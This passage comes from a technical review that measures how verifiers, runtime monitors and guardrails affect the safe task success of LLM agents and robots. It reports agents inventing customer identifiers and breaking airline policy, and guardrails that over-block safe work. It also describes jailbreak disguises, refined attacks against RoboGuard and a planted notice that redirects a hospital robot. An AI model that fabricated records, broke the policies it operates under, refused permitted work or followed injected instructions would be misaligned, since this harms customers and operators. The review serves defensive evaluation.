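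safe success rate = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ(1 − Vᵢ)

unsafe success rate = success rate − safe success rate

Many reports give the share of bad actions that the monitor blocked, but that share is a poor guide to any of these rates. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks without a monitor, then repeats them with one. In the monitored run, it proposes 150 actions that would break a rule, and the monitor blocks 141 of them, or 94%. The other nine get through, each in a different task.

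| Outcome (invented numbers) | No monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Completed, no rule broken | 40 | 42 |
| Completed, rule broken | 20 | 3 |
| Not completed, no rule broken | 30 | 49 |
| Not completed, rule broken | 10 | 6 |

With the monitor, conformance rises from 70% to 91%, and unsafe success falls from 20% to 3%. But safe success rises only from 40% to 42%, because most of the agents the monitor stopped never found a permitted way to finish. The blocking rate would still be 94% if the agent had completed none of the tasks. It would rise to 97% (282 of 291 actions) if the agent had proposed every blocked action twice, even with the same outcome in every task.

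Some studies report success and conformance separately, but not how often an agent achieved both on the same task. That combined rate is at most the lower of the two rates and at least their sum minus 100%. An agent with 94% success and 30% conformance therefore completed between 24% and 30% of its tasks safely.

Measuring safe success requires one test for task completion and another for rule violations. τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench, which supply most of the customer-service tasks below, test completion by comparing the final database with the correct one. This comparison can miss violations. In the *SOTERIA* run described earlier, an airline agent upgraded a booking in order to cancel it, and the benchmark gave full credit because the correct database also showed a cancelled booking. To find such violations, a program has to check the log of calls against the rules.

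A language model that reads the transcript is a poor substitute. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), two people labeled 120 customer-service conversations and confirmed 11 in which the agent had changed the database although the policy allowed no change. The standard language-model judge passed at least ten of the 11, and a stronger judge passed six. With the policy in its prompt, the stronger judge caught all 11 but also rejected most of the correct conversations. Across all 2,160 conversations in the study, the standard judge repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's score only 56.2% of the time.

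### Robots

The clearest gains come from Safety Chip, the LTL monitor for household robots. Yang and colleagues tested it in VirtualHome on 20 tasks with five rules each, increasing the number applied from one to five. The agent used the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Its prompt included a worked example with the correct steps for a reworded version of the same task, which made the task easy to complete, so the main difficulty was obeying the rules.

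These are the averages for the mobile-manipulation tests, in which the robot moves around and handles objects. The last column applies the bounds above.

| Condition | Success | Conformance | Implied safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier, no rules in the prompt | 94% | 30% | 24–30% |
| No verifier, rules in the prompt | 100% | 56% | 56% |
| No verifier, rules in the prompt as reworded by experts | 96% | 62% | 58–62% |
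| Safety Chip, machine-translated rules | 88% | 94% | 82–88% |
| Safety Chip, expert-checked rules | 98% | 100% | 98% |

The 30% is a weak baseline because that agent was not given the rules. An agent with the rules in its prompt reached about 60% safe success, compared with 98% for Safety Chip with expert-checked rules. The expert's review accounts for at least ten points of that gain. Review made an even larger difference in a simpler test where the rules only set the order in which the robot could visit four rooms. There, it raised success from 76% with machine-translated rules to 98%, and conformance from 84% to 100%.

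Yang and colleagues then tested two tasks on a real Spot robot, under up to ten rules. With the rules only in its prompt, the agent completed 98% of runs but obeyed all the rules in 34%. It obeyed them all in 75% of runs with fewer than five rules and in none with more than five. Safety Chip also completed 98% of runs, and it obeyed all the rules in 100%. In three further tests, the rules contradicted the task. The prompted agent continued with the task and broke the rules, while Safety Chip stopped the robot.

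In both experiments, the same automaton enforces the rules and determines the score. GPT-4 is also more than three years old, and a current model would probably follow five short written rules much more often, so the gap between prompting and checking is likely smaller today.

*SafePilot* tests whole-plan verification with repair. Xu and colleagues used 50 Blocksworld problems with 5 to 13 blocks and 50 navigation problems with 7 to 15 cities. They compared four versions of the system, running GPT-4o (2024) on both sets and the older GPT-3.5-turbo on Blocksworld:

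- one plan, which the verifier accepts or rejects;
- up to 20 rounds in which the model learns only that its plan is invalid;
- the same loop with the failing step and the broken rule in the message;
- the complete system, which also splits hard goals into sub-goals.

The published bar charts don't print the counts, so only the ranking is precise. In Blocksworld, a single attempt almost never produced a valid plan when there were many blocks. Repeated attempts did better, and adding explanations improved results noticeably. The complete system solved the most problems, although its success also fell as the number of blocks grew. It also did best on navigation.

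These counts measure how often a system produces a plan it is allowed to run. They don't measure how much harm the verifier prevented, because a plan that tries to move a covered block and a plan that breaks a safety rule both count as failures.

### A study in which checking barely helped

The 94% blocking rate that Dantas and colleagues cite comes from *The Verifier Tax*, which Sah and colleagues published in March 2026. They tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B (2025) and GLM-4-9B (2024), on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, three times each. In one design, the model acted directly. In the other two, the same model also planned each action and judged it before it ran. One judge used general criteria, and the other also had the company's policy rules in its prompt. The three designs produced 2,970 conversations in total.

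| Model and tasks | No verifier: success | No verifier: safe success | Policy verifier: success | Policy verifier: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe success passed 5% only once, when GLM-4-9B reached 5.3% on airline tasks with the general judge. Safe success was already close to zero without a verifier, and adding one mostly failed to raise it. The study is therefore weak evidence that blocking prevents agents from finishing safely, although people often cite it for that claim.

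Most of the violations were invented identifiers. In one retail task, the customer didn't want to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The benchmark's database returned an account, and the agent completed the task. Invented identifiers appeared in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail conversations. But the definition covers any identifier that doesn't come from the database, so a script that applied it literally would also flag an order number the customer had just typed.

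The 94.1% interception rate, also for GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, can't refer to the same violations. If the verifier had caught 94.1% of them and nearly every conversation still contained one, it would have issued more than 4,000 rejections on these tasks alone, but it issued about 2,500 across both models and both sets of tasks. The rate presumably covers only the kinds of violation the verifier checked for.

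The agents also recovered poorly from rejections. After at least one rejection by the policy verifier, GPT-OSS-20B completed 20.9% of airline tasks and 17.4% of retail tasks, and GLM-4-9B completed 23.9% and 6.1%. Neither model recovered from a rejection on safety grounds in retail, though GPT-OSS-20B had only three such cases. However, the agents did little better when nothing blocked them, succeeding in 21.3% of conversations with no rejection or tool error and 18.7% of those with rejections but no tool errors.

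Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low, the bottom grade on their scale, because no independent team has reproduced the figures.

### A study in which checking helped a great deal

*SOTERIA*, published by He and colleagues in November 2026, gave nearly the opposite result. They tested four models on 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, and 43 office and programming tasks from the Toolathlon benchmark. The unchecked agents had the policy in their prompts. The table gives safe success, with the share of all tasks completed in brackets where it differs.

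| Model | Airline, unchecked | Airline, *SOTERIA* | Retail, unchecked | Retail, *SOTERIA* | Toolathlon, unchecked | Toolathlon, *SOTERIA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 34.0% (48.0%) | 60.0% | 20.2% (27.2%) | 35.1% | 2.3% (11.6%) | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | 28.0% (52.0%) | 62.0% | 34.2% (37.7%) | 45.6% | 2.3% (14.0%) | 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | 30.0% (58.0%) | 70.0% | 31.6% (38.6%) | 56.1% | 4.7% (16.3%) | 9.3% |
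| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 52.0% (64.0%) | 88.0% | 46.5% (53.5%) | 90.4% | 11.6% (30.2%) | 18.6% |

Safe success rose in all 12 comparisons, and conformance was 100% in every one. Without checking, conformance ranged from 41.9% to 90.4%.

Conformance is 100% by design, because He and colleagues scored it with the same rules that the monitor enforces. If a rule is missing or too weak, as the published rule on compensation seems to be, the monitor lets violations through and the score doesn't count them. Completion is a more independent measure because the benchmarks supply their own tests for it.

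On Toolathlon, raw completion fell for two of the models, but safe success rose. Of the 43 tasks, Opus 4.6 completed 13 unchecked, five of them safely, and eight with *SOTERIA*, all safely. Haiku 4.5 went from seven completions, two of them safe, to four, all safe. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much the broken rules matter. One of them requires an agent to list the folder before it writes a file, and some users would gladly accept a correct file from an agent that had skipped this step.

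The unchecked agents may also have been weaker than necessary. *SOTERIA* set the models to low reasoning effort where they had that setting, and used the same model as both agent and customer. Unchecked Opus 4.6 completed 53.5% of retail tasks. In *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), GPT-5.4 scored 80.0% on the same benchmark without a guard, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. The models differ, but some of *SOTERIA*'s gain probably makes up for losses that a different set-up would have avoided.

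The main results also come from running each task only once. He and colleagues repeated the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three retries per plan instead of eight. Safe success averaged 50.8% with *SOTERIA*, 48.0% with the simpler monitor AgentSpec and 35.2% with no verifier. The difference between *SOTERIA* and AgentSpec is within the margin of error, but AgentSpec's conformance was only 91.2%.

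### Plan verification and the runtime monitor

To find out which part of the system helps, He and colleagues tested it on the 50 airline tasks, adding one part at a time. Each task counts for two percentage points.

| System | GPT-5.4-mini: safe success | GPT-5.4-mini: conformance | Gemini 3 Flash: safe success | Gemini 3 Flash: conformance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 44% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
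| With plan verification | 46% | 80% | 32% | 56% |
| With sub-plans as well | 50% | 80% | 38% | 58% |
| With the runtime monitor as well | 60% | 100% | 62% | 100% |

Verifying the plan added one safely completed task for GPT-5.4-mini and none for Gemini. The monitor, added last, contributed five more for GPT-5.4-mini and 12 more for Gemini. It changed the total number of completed tasks little, so it mainly turned unsafe completions into safe ones.

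Because of the order of the steps, no version combines the monitor with an unverified plan or with no plan, so the results don't show how much the verified plan contributes when the monitor is present. The closest comparison is AgentSpec, a monitor without a plan, which reached 50% safe success with GPT-5.4-mini and 36% with Gemini in the main runs, compared with 60% and 62% for *SOTERIA*. The plan may explain part of that gap, but AgentSpec's rule language also let some violations through.

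Plans probably mattered more in retail. Without checking, Opus 4.6 made the required change to an order in only 57% of the tasks that needed one, and it passed 23 customers to a human agent. In one of these tasks, it made 11 lookups, identified the right product and then gave up. With a plan that named the next step, it made the required change every time, a gain that a monitor can't produce by only blocking calls.

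Airline tasks may also be poorly suited to showing the benefits of checking a whole plan. Kang and colleagues classified the policy requirements in τ²-bench and found that only 4.7% of the airline's requirements prescribe an ordered sequence of steps, compared with 54.0% of a telecom company's. Their system, PolicyGuide, turns a policy into a flow chart. Before each reply to the customer, a language model works out which step the conversation has reached and tells the agent which comes next. Kang and colleagues measured how often GPT-5.4 completed a task in all four of four attempts. On telecom tasks, this share was 19.3% without a guard, 20.2% with a guard that checks one action at a time, and 61.4% with PolicyGuide. On airline tasks, it was 46.0% without a guard, 58.0% with the action guard, and 62.0% with PolicyGuide. PolicyGuide's verifier is a prompted model and gives no formal guarantees,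 but these results suggest that checking the whole procedure is most useful when the order of steps matters.

### Why the two results disagree

*The Verifier Tax* and *SOTERIA* use similar customer-service tasks, so the difference in their results must come from the agents, the verifiers or the scoring. Several explanations are possible, some more plausible than others.

**Forced acceptance.** When the verifier in *The Verifier Tax* rejected an agent's proposal three times in one turn, the system ran the last proposal anyway. This happened in 28 conversations, fewer than 1.5% of those with a verifier. When Sah and colleagues recalculated the results as if the system had ended those conversations instead, the success rate changed in only one setting, by a single task.

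**Prompted and formal verifiers.** A prompted judge has to notice an invented customer number by reading the conversation, while a formal rule can compare the number with earlier tool results. A study by He and colleagues tested both kinds of check with the same agents. On airline tasks, a judge built with Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails toolkit raised Gemini's conformance from 58% without a verifier to 62%, and its safe success from 28% to 32%. AgentSpec's coded rules raised them to 76% and 36%.

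But a prompted judge can work well with stronger models. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) use airline tasks to test the action guard from the comparison above. Before each change to the database, a language model reads the whole conversation and either passes the change or explains what is missing. PolicyGuard raised the share of tasks completed in all four attempts by 12 points for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by six for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Kang and colleagues removed the conversation from the prompt of a simpler version, that version blocked every legitimate change. The kind of verifier therefore can't fully explain the results.

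**Model strength** probably explains more. The agents in *The Verifier Tax* completed 5% to 29% of their tasks without a verifier, while those in *SOTERIA* completed 48% to 64% of airline tasks. A blocked agent needs the same skills to find another route as it needed to find the first.

Sah et al. scored violations with a separate audit script that looked for invented identifiers, which their verifier was poor at detecting. He et al. scored violations with the same rules their verifier enforced. This difference alone would make the verifier in Sah et al. look worse and the one in He et al. look better.

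A blocked agent in *SOTERIA* can also return to a list of its remaining steps. This may help explain the better recovery, but the list's contribution is unknown without a test of the monitor alone.

### Results side by side

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote four small functions that check an airline customer-service agent's proposed calls against the airline's database. With GPT-4o-mini, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. Nearly all of the gain came from the function that checks whether a booking is eligible for cancellation, which was right all 161 times it blocked a call. Another function was right only 5% of the time. On retail tasks, where the tools already refuse most forbidden calls, the functions added little.

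Im found no significant benefit from three kinds of gate, which checked the evidence before a change, sent a rejected change back to the agent for correction, or handed the conversation to a person. Without gates, agents made a forbidden change in 11.1% of conversations. In the conversations Im traced, the gates rejected valid requests because they relied on a summary that left out the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity.

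The table also includes Agent-C (the solver-based monitor) and SELP (the constrained decoder for drones). "Four of four" means the agent completed the task in all four attempts.

| Study | Model | Tasks | Measure | Unchecked | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, Safety Chip | GPT-4 (2023) | household | safe success | 56% | 98% |
| Xu and colleagues, *SafePilot* | GPT-4o (2024) | Blocksworld | valid plans | almost none on large problems | more at every size |
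| Sah and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B (2025), GLM-4-9B (2024) | airline, retail | safe success | 0.0–2.6% | 0.0–5.3% |
| He and colleagues, *SOTERIA* | four models (2025–26) | airline | safe success | 28–52% | 60–88% |
| Kang and colleagues, PolicyGuard | GPT-5.4 (2026) | airline | four of four | 46% | 58% |
| Kang and colleagues, PolicyGuide | GPT-5.4 (2026) | airline, retail, telecom | four of four | 42% | 62% |
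| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini (2024) | airline | success | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Im | several | airline, retail | forbidden changes | 11.1% | no significant change |
| Kamath and colleagues, Agent-C | Qwen3-32B (2025) | retail | safe success | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Wu and colleagues, SELP | a trained 7B model | drones | safe success | 80.8% | 95.2% |

The rows aren't a ranking, because the tasks, rules and measures differ. Comparisons within a row are more reliable.

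### Tokens, money and time

In *The Verifier Tax*, the designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the agent alone and made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls. Token use grew faster than the number of calls because each call also processed the earlier plans and criticisms. With the policy verifier, GPT-OSS-20B's average airline conversation grew from about 32,500 tokens to 90,100. The longest 5% of GLM-4-9B's airline conversations with the general judge used at least 355,000 tokens each.

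*SOTERIA* writes a new plan for every turn of a conversation, which makes it expensive for customer service. A Toolathlon task needs only one plan, and there the system costs less than the unchecked agent because it takes fewer useless steps. Dividing the cost per task by the safe success rate gives the cost of each safely completed task:

| Tasks and model | Per task, unchecked | Per task, *SOTERIA* | Per safe completion, unchecked | Per safe completion, *SOTERIA* |
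|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-5.4-mini | $0.03 | $0.13 | $0.09 | $0.21 |
| Airline, Opus 4.6 | $0.32 | $0.80 | $0.61 | $0.90 |
| Retail, Opus 4.6 | $0.37 | $0.64 | $0.80 | $0.71 |
| Toolathlon, Opus 4.6 | $0.97 | $0.43 | $8.36 | $2.32 |

A company may care more about the cost of avoiding each violation. On airline tasks, *SOTERIA* added about nine cents per task for GPT-5.4-mini and removed 29 violations in 50 tasks, or 16 cents per violation. Opus 4.6 committed only 11 violations and its tokens cost more, so avoiding one cost about $2.17. Both amounts are small compared with the cost of a wrongly cancelled flight, but probably not compared with the cost of a minor violation such as an unlisted folder.

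The monitor's checks take almost no time, unlike planning. With GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks, the median step took about one second with the monitor and 2.5 seconds without it, because blocking a bad call early saved the agent from long detours. Reddy and colleagues' functions make no model calls, while PolicyGuard makes one for every proposed change to the database. Broader comparisons of speed aren't possible yet. Of the six enforcement systems that Dantas and colleagues compared, only AgentSpec had a measured overhead in milliseconds, and none of the studies in their review measured the effect on total task time.

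### Whether stronger models gain less

The gain in percentage points is often smaller for stronger models, as it was with Agent-C. PolicyGuard added 16 points for GPT-5.4-mini, 12 for the larger GPT-5.4, and 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which already completed 72% of tasks in all four attempts.

However, a strong model has fewer failures left to fix. PolicyGuard removed 22% of the remaining failures for GPT-5.4, 23% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 21% for Sonnet 4.6. These rates are partly so close by luck, since there were only 50 tasks, but there is no sign that the guard works less well with better models. On airline tasks, *SOTERIA* removed 39% of GPT-5.4-mini's failures and 75% of those of the stronger Opus 4.6. A stronger model may be better at following a plan and at using the reason for a rejection.

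False blocks matter more as models improve, just as repair guided by an unreliable judge does more harm when most plans are already valid. Suppose checking spoils 5% of the tasks that the agent would have completed safely and rescues 20% of the others. An agent that starts at 50% safe success then gains 7.5 percentage points, one that starts at 80% stays the same, and one that starts at 90% loses 2.5 points.

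Kang and colleagues measured such a loss in their PolicyGuard tests. ToolGuard, a set of coded checks without access to the conversation, raised GPT-5.4's score from 46% to 52% but lowered Sonnet 4.6's from 72% to 58%. With ToolGuard, Sonnet correctly refused every forbidden request in all four attempts. But it reliably completed only five of the 26 tasks that required a permitted change, compared with 13 without ToolGuard.

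A check that lowers safe success can still be worthwhile if it prevents serious harm. Fairly strong models still attempt forbidden actions. Reddy and colleagues wrote functions that blocked at least one call in 43 of 250 airline runs with GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, and success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. They ran each task only five times and haven't repeated the test, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

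All the models in these comparisons are behind the frontier as of December 2026. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are several generations old, and even the strongest, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, have more capable successors. A verifier that helped an older model may mostly block good actions from a newer one, so designers who switch models should measure again how many task failures the verifier prevents and how many it causes.

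## How a plan that passed its checks can still do harm

A plan can pass verification and still do harm if someone mistranslated a rule, the verifier started from the wrong state, an action does not have its modelled effect, no rule covers the danger, or an attacker tampered with the instructions.

### The verifier has the wrong state

Suppose the verifier reads the stove's state from a sensor that wrongly shows "off" 2% of the time when the stove is on. When this happens, the planning model has no reason to turn the stove off, so it writes Pick salmon, MoveTo fridge, Open, PutIn, Close, Done. The verifier accepts this plan because it is correct for the recorded state, and the robot then opens the fridge beside a lit stove.

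The wrong reading would also make the verifier reject the safe plan, draft 4, at its first step, because TurnOff requires the stove to be on.

The robot therefore obeys rule 1 in 98% of runs when the stove is lit. If it stores fish twice a day and the stove is lit half the time, it will break the rule about seven times a year (730 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 7.3). None of these breaches would appear in the log because it contains the same wrong readings, so measured conformance would still be 100%.

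A second reading helps most when its errors are independent of the first reading's. Both are then wrong 0.04% of the time, or about one breach in seven years. But if a stuck sensor causes half of the wrong readings, repeating those readings gives the same wrong answer, and the error rate falls only to about 1%. A different kind of sensor, such as a meter on the stove's power supply, is therefore more useful than a second reading from the same one.

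The designer can also make the plan less dependent on the sensor. TurnOff could drop its requirement that the stove is on, and Open could require that the robot has turned the knob to "off" during the current task. The robot would then turn the knob whatever the sensor shows, which takes a few seconds.

A correct reading can also go out of date. Someone may light the stove while the robot is walking to the fridge. A fresh reading just before Open catches most such changes, but not those made while the door is open. Software agents have the same problem when a passenger boards after the agent checks whether the flight has been flown but before it cancels the booking. The best remedy there is for the cancellation tool to repeat the check when it changes the database.

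Perception errors can even prevent a safety rule from being written. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which writes its safety rules from the robot's current map. In one test, the robot had instructions to find a person and collide with them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard had no rule about people and let the robot explore. Once a person appeared on the map, RoboGuard added a rule and blocked the collision. If the detector had missed or mislabelled the person, RoboGuard would have had no rule against the collision. A bumper or distance sensor that stops the robot for any obstacle would still work, because it doesn't need to identify the obstacle.

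When a robot misidentifies an object, the mistake may cause no trouble until much later. Kim and colleagues make this point about errors in long tasks generally. For example, a robot that mistakes drain cleaner for cooking oil can safely carry the bottle across the kitchen, but it causes harm when it pours. The robot should therefore identify an object again just before any step where a mistake would be dangerous.

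### Actions that don't work as modelled

A step can be valid in the action model and still fail. Bui and colleagues found that 71% of the steps in SAGE's plans succeeded in simulation, compared with 60% for simpler planners. SAGE had one-seventeenth as many precondition failures as the single-prompt planner, so most of its remaining failures probably involved things its five kinds of fact can't describe, such as an object out of reach.

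The remedy is to compare the result of each action with its predicted effects before the next action relies on them. After Pick, a sensor in the gripper should confirm that the robot is holding something. He and colleagues do this for software agents by checking each result against the tool's contract, but the result is only the tool's own report. If a cancellation tool returns a confirmation number without changing the database, the result may still satisfy the contract, and only a separate lookup would reveal the error.

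*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeGate, which runs checks before and after an action. Before the action, it tests the action's own conditions. Afterward, it tests the conditions that must always hold. It tests for emergencies both times. Any violation halts the robot, and the planner can't restart it.

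Checks on symbols can't determine whether a movement is geometrically possible. The preconditions of PutIn, for example, don't require the dish to fit on the shelf. To find such problems before the robot moves, the designer can link the task plan to a motion planner:

1. Take the first step of the plan and search for a path along which the arm and its load hit nothing.
2. If there is a path, update the positions of all objects and go on to the next step.
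3. If not, report the reason to the language model as a new fact, such as "the dish does not fit on the top shelf".
4. Verify the repaired plan again, since the new steps may break a rule.

Positions matter because one step can block another. A dish at the front of the shelf may prevent the robot from reaching the milk behind it. A motion planner's failure to find a path also doesn't always prove that none exists, since many planners stop at a time limit.

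Even a good path can become unsafe when something moves, so the robot also needs a check while it is moving. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that models the gripper and nearby obstacles as ellipsoids and corrects a movement only when a collision is imminent. The filter covers only the current movement, so it complements plan verification but can't replace it. For tasks with a lot of physical contact, Kim and colleagues find little formal support, and safety claims rest mainly on test runs.

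### Harm that no rule forbids

Some harm goes unnoticed because the verifier has no way to represent it. The household simulator AI2-THOR, for example, has no "wet" state, so a check of its final state can't detect that a robot has poured water over a laptop. To catch this, the designer would have to write a rule about the pouring action.

Other harm comes from combining actions that are each allowed on their own. *RoboSafe* (2025), which presents a guardrail that checks each action as it comes up, includes the task of putting a fork into a microwave and turning the microwave on. A rule can forbid this combination, but someone has to think of it, and 50 household objects form 1,225 pairs.

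Harm can also build up across tasks. Suppose an airline agent may pay up to $50 in compensation per conversation, and it pays the same customer $50 in each of 40 conversations. Each conversation's log passes the verifier's checks, but the airline has paid $2,000. The verifier could prevent this by checking a running total per customer instead of starting each conversation with an empty log. Dantas and colleagues warn about steps that look plausible one at a time but do serious damage together, and note that runtime monitors' guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences.

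SafeGate tries to find unlisted hazards before planning starts. A language model examines the command, the surroundings and the person the robot is serving, and looks for physical, psychological, operational and after-the-fact hazards in each. A program then checks each hazard against a library of hand-written safety conditions. If a hazard has no match, SafeGate doesn't run the command until a person has written conditions for that hazard. If important information is missing, such as what is in a bottle, SafeGate asks for it.

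On a set of 230 commands written for the study, SafeGate accepted none of the unsafe commands and 92.8% of the safe ones. GPT-4o with a safety prompt also accepted no unsafe commands, but it accepted only 51.8% of the safe ones. In a separate test with 30 simulated hazards, SafeGate blocked all 30 and RoboGuard let 28 through. But all 30 scenarios were dangerous, so a system that refused everything would have done as well as SafeGate. SafeGate's weak point is its first step, because no later stage checks for hazards that the language model overlooks there.

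### Benchmarks for unlisted hazards

Several benchmarks test whether household agents avoid dangers that no rule names. The best known, *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024), has 450 hazardous tasks and 300 safe ones in AI2-THOR. It evaluates nine agent designs on these tasks, using GPT-4.

When the instruction listed the dangerous actions in detail, the most cautious agent refused 10% of the tasks and most agents refused none. A GPT-4 judge considered one agent's plans likely to complete the harmful task in 69% of cases. Agents that did less harm mostly did so because they planned poorly. Yin and colleagues used the agents' success on safe tasks to estimate that refusals and deliberate failures together accounted for less than 23% of outcomes for every agent.

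The wording of the instruction strongly affected how often it was refused. One agent refused 19% of concrete instructions, such as putting eggs in a microwave and turning it on, but 48% of the most abstract ones, such as "causing harm to property". GPT-4 apparently recognised words for harm more easily than actions that lead to it. A rule on the action itself avoids this weakness, but somebody has to write a rule for each harmful action.

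Yin and colleagues also had GPT-4 inspect each step and stop the agent if the step looked unsafe. This blocked some detailed hazardous tasks but also many safe ones, and it barely helped with long tasks, such as cooking a potato on a burner that must be turned off again within two steps.

Later benchmarks give more detail about where safety fails. AGENTSAFE (2025) scores perception, planning and execution separately on 1,350 hazardous tasks. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), many agents perceived the hazards but didn't plan around them. IS-Bench (2025) has 161 household scenarios with 388 risks. *EMBGuard* (2026) explains that some of IS-Bench's safety conditions must hold during the task and others only at the end, much like the two kitchen rules. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that prompting agents to reason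 about safety made them safer on IS-Bench but lowered task completion.

The newest benchmarks focus on hazards that depend on the scene. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) gives the example of a switch that powers a soldering iron lying on a wooden desk. "Turn on the switch" is harmless in most rooms, so a filter that reads only the instruction can't detect the danger. *GuardianBench* (2026) pairs a safe and an unsafe instruction for each of 1,512 scenes, so a model can't score well by reacting to the picture alone. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) takes its hazards from safety standards and insurance surveys, and uses the simulator's state to decide whether harm occurred in 91 dangerous scenes.

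These benchmarks mostly test the planning model, but a designer can also use them to test a rule set. Each dangerous plan that passes the verifier points to a missing rule or fact.

### RoboGuard and hostile instructions

The harm described so far has been accidental, but an attacker can also disguise a harmful request so that the planning model does not refuse it. RoboGuard, one of the first robot guardrails designed to defend against such attacks, works in two stages.

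In the first stage, a separate language model gets a few general rules, a description of the robot's actions and the current map. It reasons through each rule and writes LTL formulas for the objects on the map. This model never receives the user's request, so a disguised request can't influence it directly. In the second stage, a program converts the formulas into an automaton and uses it to check the proposed plan. If the plan fails, RoboGuard replaces it with behaviour that satisfies the formulas.

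Ravichandran and colleagues tested this by giving a wheeled robot 70 harmful requests, such as blocking an emergency exit, each in three simulated environments. GPT-4o both planned the robot's actions and wrote the rules.

| Type of request | Unsafe plans executed without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixed disguise | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Automatically refined disguise | 92.3% | 2.3% |
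| The same, refined with full access to RoboGuard's internal state | – | 5.2% |

With RoboGuard, the robot still completed all the safe tasks. RoboGuard stopped every attack in tests on the real robot. Its failures in other tests came from the first stage, for example when the rule writer didn't treat a hammer as a possible weapon. Without the written reasoning, the attack success rate in the office environment rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

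Later tests by other groups were less favourable, although the tasks differ:

| Test | Harmful requests | Harm rate without a guardrail | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taheri and colleagues | RoboGuard's own 70 | 98.6% | 5.7% |
| The same, attacker sees RoboGuard's rules and verdicts | RoboGuard's own 70 | – | 10.0% |
| Taheri and colleagues | 97 long instructions, most with one harmful part | 100% | 9.3% |
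| Wang and colleagues | 300 tasks from SafeAgentBench | 47.7% | 23.9% |
| Obi and colleagues | 100 unsafe commands | – | 39.0% accepted |

The 5.7% is four requests out of 70, so its difference from the original 2.3% may be due to chance. More importantly, Taheri and colleagues traced every harmful plan that got through to a wrong formula. In one case, the robot was supposed to leave an oven on with its door open. The rule writer produced a formula that forbade turning the oven off, and RoboGuard enforced it exactly as written.

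A good system would drop the harmful part of each long instruction and do the rest, but RoboGuard handled only 16.5% of these instructions correctly. RuleGraph, which Taheri and colleagues propose, handled 83.5% correctly and let no attack through. It judges each part of the instruction, plans for the acceptable parts and checks the result against each relevant rule.

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attached six guardrails to the same household agent and measured harm under attack and the effect on safe tasks. RoboGuard halved the harm. Its three original rules cover privacy, injury and hazardous areas, while half of SafeAgentBench's hazard types concern property, which may explain part of the gap between this result and RoboGuard's earlier ones. The table shows some of the other guardrails. Llama Guard and EMBGuard are trained safety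 classifiers, which here check the text of the finished plan.

| Guardrail | Harm under attack | Safe tasks wrongly blocked | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | – | 64.8% |
| AgentSpec | 35.6% | 3.4% | 63.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 21.2% | 21.7% | 53.0% |
| EMBGuard | 19.6% | 31.1% | 45.8% |
| RoboSafe | 5.8% | 91.0% | 11.3% |

RoboSafe prevented the most harm, but mainly by stopping nearly everything. AgentSpec prevented far less harm than in its developers' own test, where the rules closely matched the hazards. Adding the camera image to Llama Guard's input raised the harm rate to 34.1% and lowered the rate of wrongful blocking to 11.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary household pictures make the signs of an attack harder to detect.

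### Keeping the verifier's inputs away from the planner

A hostile instruction can be physically safe to follow. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a hospital robot delivering medicine to Station 101. On the way, its camera sees a notice that redirects all deliveries to Station 103. The new route is physically safe, so a safety check accepts it, but nobody with authority has approved the change.

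Their remedy is a mission that the operator signs digitally. It lists the permitted robot, objects, places, actions and times, and a program checks every proposed action against it. Each piece of information is also labeled with its source. Text from the camera can describe the surroundings but can't change the destination, and the planning model can propose actions but can't authorize them. If Station 101 really is closed, the operator signs a new mission.

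In 240 trials with two planning models, the models followed an unauthorised change 109 times, and the program rejected all 109 resulting actions. This is expected, since the program compares each action with a signed list. This comparison doesn't protect against perception errors, and Chepuri and Srivastava acknowledge that the system can still fail if the robot confuses two rooms.

The same separation should apply to everything the verifier uses:

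| Input | Where it should come from | What could happen if the planner controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | a reviewed file | rule 1 disappears |
| Current state | sensors and tool results | the stove counts as off because the plan's text says so |
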